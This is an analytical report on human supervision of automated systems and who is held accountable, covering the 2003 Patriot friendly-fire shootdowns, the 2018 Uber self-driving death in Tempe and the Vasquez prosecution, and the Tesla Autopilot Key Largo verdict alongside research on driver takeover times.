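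The board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign.

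The Army's own inquiry began with the crews. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, worried about their lack of vigilance and their trust in the automation. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train, and traced the problem to causes that arose long before the boredom.

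Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. As in the industrial plants Bainbridge described, designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without testing whether anyone could do it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

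Hawley has a stake in this explanation, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 without effect. But the defence analyst Paul Scharre, cited in *Machine Failing*, also wrote that testing had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley criticised his own profession too. He reviewed some 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that they had concentrated on things like controls and display symbols while the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it.

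Accounts differ on how much expert crews would have helped. Hawley wanted operators with enough expertise to question the system's classification. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override it. It puts more weight on how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software, which soldiers tried only when it was nearly finished. The second view seems closer to the truth for the Tornado, because an expert might have known to distrust the symbol but would still have needed a way to find out what was really there.

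### What a veto can do without independent information

Even when a classifier is very reliable, a large share of its alarms can be false if nearly everything it tracks is friendly. Suppose Patriot had correctly classified the aircraft on 99.99% of the 41,000 sorties, an invented figure. It would still have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles about four times. With the nine real missiles, crews would have seen about 13 alarms, nearly a third of them false.

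Now suppose that all 13 alarms look the same on the display, and that every shot hits. The table shows what the crews could achieve:

| What the crews do | Friendly aircraft shot down | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on every alarm | 4 | 0 |
| Veto half the alarms at random | 2 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Veto every alarm | 0 | 9 |
| Veto only when a separate source identifies a friendly aircraft, which it does for three of the four | 1 | 0 |

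Without the separate source, the crews can save aircraft only by letting the same proportion of missiles through. Perfectly calibrated trust would not change this, because the crews would know that 31% of alarms were false but not which ones. As in the reliance calculation for the evacuation robot, a check that misses all of the machine's errors takes time without any benefit.

The real crews were slightly less helpless, because they could wait for the radar to collect more data. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would have meant relying on the same system to correct itself, and risking their own lives if it had been right the first time.

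A second opinion also helps little if it shares the first one's fault. Two batteries misidentified White's jet. If interference between nearby radars caused the ghost tracks, the batteries agreed because of the same error, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. A useful check would have come from a separate source, such as a flight plan or an air controller who knew where the jet was.

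After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was close to the third row of the table. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so Hawley thought the order had effectively taken Patriot out of the fight, though luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

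The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is in use, Patriot does not fire unless the operators consent to each engagement. This protects aircraft when a crew is confused or slow, but it gives the crew no new evidence. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a person may have approved that shot.

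The Army also taught crews to question the system's classifications, and it tested a new battalion command post meant to give them a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent in that test.

### What happened to the people involved

The US investigation of the Tornado shootdown found no negligence by the Patriot crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported when the findings came out that nobody had been charged or disciplined.

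After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias. He does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear because General John Abizaid, the head of US Central Command, had asked for a review. A military spokeswoman did not know the outcome of that review. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and wanted no punishment.

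The public record mentions no penalty for senior commanders or for Raytheon. The British summary never names the company, and the Defense Science Board's mentions it only in a list of briefings. Hawley traced the crews' failings to decisions by designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders over many years. He is probably right, but it is difficult to hold any one of so many people to account. These accounts record a recommended punishment for only one person, the tactical director, who had a few moments to act on a false track.

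### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording may change soon or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that curtailed human judgment or shortened testing. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to more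 friendly fire.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The F/A-18 case supports this because the error began with a false track, before any missile launched.

Hawley criticises such policies as too easy to satisfy. Air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, developers and commanders would say they had met it when they had little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

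The official reply is that human judgment means involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the directive does not require manual control of it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Gallego's letter also credits the 2023 version with procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow people to terminate an engagement.

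This is a reasonable answer for weapons that must act faster than people can. In 2003, the most important decisions included running Patriot largely automatically among thousands of friendly flights and letting a battery operate without its communications equipment. Commanders had far more time to make those decisions than the crew had to make theirs. But if the policy relies on commanders' judgment, investigators need to examine that judgment as closely as the crew's actions in the last minute.

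## Uber's test car in Tempe: a safety driver convicted

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the car's safety driver. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had almost no way to check their system's output, Vasquez could check her car's by looking through the windscreen.

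### The last six seconds

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the second-by-second record of the crash. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, doing about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car's radar detected her from about 350 feet away.

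| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Found no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated it as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would carry on along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between those two predictions |
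| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated it as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would carry on along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found it partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found a collision imminent and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after it.

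The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When avoiding a collision would take hard braking, above about 0.7 g, the software waited while it rechecked the hazard. Vasquez could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. If the software's maximum braking could still prevent the crash after the wait, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just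 to make a collision less severe.

Even without the delay, the software's cap on how quickly braking could build up would have limited how much the car slowed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within the software's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have reached Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. With the looser cap that Uber adopted after the crash, the estimate is a little over 20 mph. The software lost far more time in the four seconds before that point, when it kept treating her as a new object and starting over.

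### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in roughly the three minutes before the impact. Her final glance began about six seconds before it and lasted about five.

Vasquez and the investigators disagreed about what she was looking at. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the dashboard tablet where operators logged unusual events. The tablet's data show that she had not used it for 19 minutes. Video from before the drive shows her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

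The NTSB concluded that the safety driver was looking at her personal phone. That is the most likely explanation, but the phone was outside the camera's view, and the streaming records can't show whether she was watching the programme or only had it on.

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and until then even a careful driver might not have noticed Herzberg. Investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the video shows. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

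The 1.9 seconds apply to someone who is driving. A supervisor must also judge whether the car is about to deal with the hazard itself, and Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent. That judgement would have taken some of the time. An attentive safety driver could probably still have slowed the car considerably, but it is less certain that she would have stopped it.

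### Uber's choices

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one at the wheel to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after installing a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Cruise was using two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). A second person can spot a hazard that the first one misses, and it is harder to take out a phone with a colleague in the next seat.

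The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact.

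Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crossing on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. The technical problem was real, but the companies could have solved it before putting the car on public roads.

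Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and it banned phones. A poster in its garage showed a driver looking at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait", according to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a reprint of Lauren Smiley's article about Vasquez in Wired. Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but managers seldom looked at the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and retrained nine of them and fired the other nine.

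The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had completed the loop 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's training also prepared operators for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The software did not account for them, so the operator had to compensate for this gap in a car with no working backup.

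When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and drove at 25 mph or less. It installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

### The official causes

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It then listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving division:

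- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

It described all three as "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Uber's division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

The two remaining factors were "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement. The median had signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing, but it also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Arizona did not require companies to submit an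 application if they tested with a person in the car, so Uber didn't need anyone's approval to go from two operators to one.

Visual Expert, a website where an expert argues against convicting Vasquez, objects that the NTSB contradicted itself by stressing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor's failure as the cause. This isn't quite a contradiction, since a predictable failure can still cause a crash. But the choice of main cause looks debatable. Herzberg would also have lived if the software had recognised her, and the statement of probable cause never directly mentions that failure.

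### Complacency in the laboratory

The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple computer flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored gauges and corrected faults. The computer sometimes missed a fault, which the participant then had to catch.

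*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. A gauge went wrong 16 times in every ten minutes. For half the participants, the computer consistently caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable, but also to focus on the other two tasks.

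After the first 40 minutes, participants whose computer varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability still caught few. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

When reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference. The researchers attributed this to people forming an early opinion of a machine that always performs the same way. The result complicates the NTSB's statement that better automation makes operators more complacent, although both computers missed faults far more often than a test car meets a pedestrian it can't classify. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

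When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. Complacency in these experiments depended heavily on how people divided their attention. This supports having the driver only watch the road, as Uber did before it merged the two jobs and again after the crash. It doesn't show that such a driver could keep watching for weeks, because participants had something to catch on the gauges every few minutes.

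### Was her inattention avoidable?

Later research found that people's attention declined over time when they monitored semi-automated trains. The NTSB had also found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of private cars with driver assistance. Uber's discipline records listed 18 violations by safety drivers. Managers checked too little for us to calculate a rate from these, but they show that Vasquez's behaviour was not unusual enough to surprise her employer.

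There is also evidence that she could have paid attention. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but the one for Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The television programme started at about the time she set out, so boredom on that drive cannot explain why she put it on. Complacency from 73 earlier laps might explain why doing so felt safe. But she still decided to put on a programme at work, whereas Bainbridge described people gradually losing attention while trying to watch a screen.

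Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber had become complacent too. He believed the company dropped the second person partly because the car was performing so well.

### The prosecution

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The criminal case took more than five years. Bill Montgomery, the prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed it to Yavapai County because his office had previously worked with Uber. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), agreed to review the evidence solely to decide on charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report on the crash, she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter quoted by Phoenix New Times. Fortune (2019) reported that she wanted police to investigate Vasquez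 further. The case then went back to Maricopa County.

On 15 September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly putting someone at risk of death or injury, so the plea ended the case without a court deciding whether she had caused Herzberg's death.

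### Should Vasquez have been convicted?

The best case for convicting Vasquez is that her main job was to watch the road, and she chose to look elsewhere. She had three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. Herzberg was in view long enough that someone watching would probably have reacted in time. Vasquez had already looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during her first lap. Anyone who does that in a moving car can foresee killing somebody. On the NTSB's evidence, she seems to meet the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues set out. She also had a working brake pedal, which is more control than Elish's term "moral crumple zone" suggests. Uber's carelessness doesn't excuse hers, because both can be to blame for the same death.

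The best argument against convicting her starts with the job Uber gave her. Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, at which nobody has to watch the road, but she had to watch it constantly, alone and with almost nothing to do. Uber had caught other operators using phones and still left its cameras largely unmonitored. Streetsblog USA reported that the company admitted underestimating how difficult the cars would be for their drivers. Visual Expert argues that the police ignored how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one. Streetsblog California's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that safety advocates criticized prosecutors for charging her while leaving out her employer, the vehicle's designers and whoever had designed a dangerous street.

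These objections are stronger against the original charge than against the plea. To prove negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to show that Vasquez's inattention caused the death, but even an attentive supervisor who waited to see whether the car would brake might have hit Herzberg. Endangerment doesn't require that proof, because looking away for a third of the trip put people at risk whether or not the car hit anyone.

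Charging nobody else is harder to justify. Uber paid the family, but its managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, knew how rarely anyone checked, and sent the rest out alone. A prosecutor could have asked a jury whether that was reckless too, without disputing anything the NTSB found about Vasquez.

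## Tesla driver assistance: the car owner as supervisor

Rafaela Vasquez had three weeks of training and was paid to watch the road. A Tesla owner who switches on the company's driver assistance takes on much the same job without the training or pay, usually while making a trip of their own. In August 2025, a Miami jury had to decide how much one such owner and Tesla were each at fault for a young woman's death.

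### What the car asks of its owner

Autopilot uses cruise control to keep its distance from the car ahead and Autosteer to stay in its lane. Full Self-Driving, which Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in 2024, also changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 driver assistance, so the owner must be ready to take over without being asked.

A Tesla owner has to do very little to become a supervisor. In a 2019 Model S, the owner enabled Autosteer on the touchscreen while parked, and the car then displayed a reminder to hold the wheel each time the owner engaged Autosteer. The manual had several pages of warnings, but nobody checked whether the owner had read them.

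The car monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force for too long, it displayed a message, then chimed, and eventually disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout. A driver could pass this check while reading a text message by keeping a hand on the wheel. Tesla later began using a camera inside the car to monitor the driver as well.

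Uber could retrain or fire a safety driver who broke its rules, though it seldom checked whether drivers were following them. Tesla doesn't employ the owners who supervise its driver assistance, but it can take the feature away from them, and it has a record of every warning the car gives.

### The crash in Key Largo

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on which claims could go to trial, describes a crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. George McGee bought the Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April, he was using Autopilot a few miles from home, on a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph while the car continued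 to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. He was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign, and a Chevrolet Tahoe was parked on the far side. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact with only a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see because he was looking at the floor. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

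McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He said he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked specificity, because it was about right for stop signs but much too high for obstacles.

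In three months of ownership, the driver had 23 strikeouts, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot, because the car treated this as a new drive. On the last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. All this was in Tesla's data, but the company neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

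### The case against Tesla, and its defence

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three design defects that their experts alleged: the car let drivers re-engage Autopilot immediately after a strikeout, let them use it on any road with lane markings although Tesla had designed it for divided highways, and neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles. The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reported that part of this claim was that drivers could not easily get at the warnings in the manual, although the warnings themselves looked clear enough.

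Tesla's marketing played a less direct part in the case. The judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account from the defence side, Tesla's public statements still mattered to whether the jury could award punitive damages. Tesla had released a video saying the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. There was no evidence that McGee had seen or heard either statement, and he didn't think Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas without using their hands.

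Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the car was not defective, that the company had given extensive warnings, and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The plaintiffs' own experts had conceded that drivers without Autopilot also reach for phones, that others had run the same stop sign, and that nobody could know whether McGee would have been watching the road if Autopilot had been unavailable.

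That last admission weakens the plaintiffs' case but does not settle it. A driver who has to steer at 62 mph can't search the floor for long before the car leaves its lane, and Autosteer removes that reason to sit up. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings attributed the crash to complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. I think the Park-and-Drive loophole is the hardest part of the design to defend, because Tesla had already decided that a driver with a strikeout should lose Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

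### How 33% of the blame became $243 million

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million autopilot crash* (2026). These are compensatory damages, meant to make up for what the victims lost, and Tesla owes only its share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of the total was for Benavides Leon's parents, so Tesla's part of that is about $19.5 million. McGee's share of the total was $86.43 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

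The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. These punish a defendant for its own conduct and discourage others from copying it, so there is no reason to reduce them by McGee's share of the fault. Tesla, with a third of the blame, therefore owed $242.57 million, nearly twice the value of the whole harm.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. It wants the whole verdict thrown out, but its earlier motion also set out fallback positions on the money:

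| Outcome | Compensatory ($m) | Punitive ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.57 | 200 | 242.57 |
| Florida's cap is three times Tesla's own share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| The Constitution limits punitive damages to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| Florida law allows no punitive damages here | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |

The second row depends on which amount the cap multiplies. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the jury's award. Tesla also asked for the total compensatory damages to be reduced to $69 million at most, which would make its share about $22.8 million.

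WLF (2026), a legal foundation supporting Tesla, argues that punitive damages are unavailable because the company followed industry standards and the driver bore most of the fault. The argument about industry standards is stronger, because a driver's recklessness has little bearing on whether Tesla's own conduct deserved punishment, especially if Tesla could see the recklessness in its data.

The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

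### Kevin Aziz Riad

A criminal court can't assign each party a percentage of the blame. On 29 December 2019, eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

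A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had registered Riad's hand on the wheel, so he was supervising by the car's main test of attention. The crash data also showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the impact.

Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. They had to decide whether Riad had driven with gross negligence, and a badly designed attention check could at most have helped to excuse him. The jury in Miami could find the owner mostly at fault and still hold Tesla liable for the rest. A civil suit therefore seems better suited than a prosecution to a death with two plausible causes, although someone must have the money and patience to bring one.

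### How long it takes to take over

McGee never got a usable warning, and he might not have had time to respond to one. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to take control. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

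Comparisons within the same study show what made the difference:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

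Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking control, which explains the first row. A quick takeover may therefore indicate an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should aim to give people more time, not simply make them faster. They found no consistent effect of age.

A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond needs more warning than that, because the car still has to brake. At 62 mph, a car covers 247 feet in that time, and hard braking at 0.8 g takes about another 160 feet. According to Tesla's manual, the collision warning monitored up to 525 feet ahead. A warning at that distance would leave an average driver room to stop, but anyone who took more than about four seconds would hit the obstacle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews a study in which older drivers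 who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, though the situation was not urgent.

Average takeover times obscure the drivers most likely to crash, who respond much more slowly than most. Some studies' averages also leave out participants who never responded. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and people respond about a second faster on their second attempt than on their first. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency because a crash hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't establish a safe time budget.

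Drivers are sometimes at least as quick to take over on the road as in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. But those were test drivers whose job was to expect trouble, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly an owner using a phone would take over.

Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, which Liang and colleagues think is too rigid. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning gave drivers about six seconds more than the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

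The danger of a collision also often grows for a while after a driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analyzed 2,031 takeovers in recordings of 364 drivers using assistance on real roads. In each takeover, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance switched off. They calculated the time to collision at each moment by dividing the gap by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, its lowest value in the five seconds after the takeover was below its lowest value in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

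### Names, warnings and the 2023 recall

There is decent evidence that a driver-assistance system's name affects what people expect of it. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, surveyed about 2,000 American drivers about the names of five such systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured beliefs about a name, mostly among people who had never used the system. McGee knew his car was not self-driving, so a more modest name might not have corrected his mistake.

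Attention warnings change drivers' behaviour, though perhaps not in the way their designers want. In a study the institute published in 2024, 14 people drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond before a warning escalated, much as McGee had learned about Park and Drive, but the researchers cautioned that this did not mean they were paying more attention to the road.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla updated the software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. Four months later, NHTSA reported 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It described a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do, and said the name Autopilot could encourage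 overtrust. It also opened an inquiry into the recall, because updated cars were still crashing and owners could easily reverse part of the remedy.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales. Tesla changed its marketing and by February 2026 had avoided the suspension. Federal regulators have shifted their attention to Full Self-Driving. NHTSA opened one investigation in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility and another a year later over traffic violations. In June 2026, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing the agency to investigate the system fully.

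### When does a crash count?

In their letter, the senators also challenged how Tesla counts crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla attributes a crash to its driver assistance if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. A crash eight seconds after the driver took over must therefore be reported to the government but does not appear in Tesla's safety figures for the system. The Key Largo crash, where the interval was 1.65 seconds, would count under both rules.

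Tesla calls its rule conservative because it includes crashes in which the driver had already taken over. The claim has some merit, because if someone switches the system off at a motorway exit and hits a car at the lights 20 seconds later, the software probably did not cause the crash. NHTSA's window is wide so that investigators can look at each case, and it was not designed to produce a crash rate.

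Still, five seconds is a little short. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts they studied had not resolved within five seconds of the takeover. Very few conflicts end in a crash, so we can't infer from this how many crashes Tesla's figures leave out, but the company could settle the question by publishing its results for both windows.

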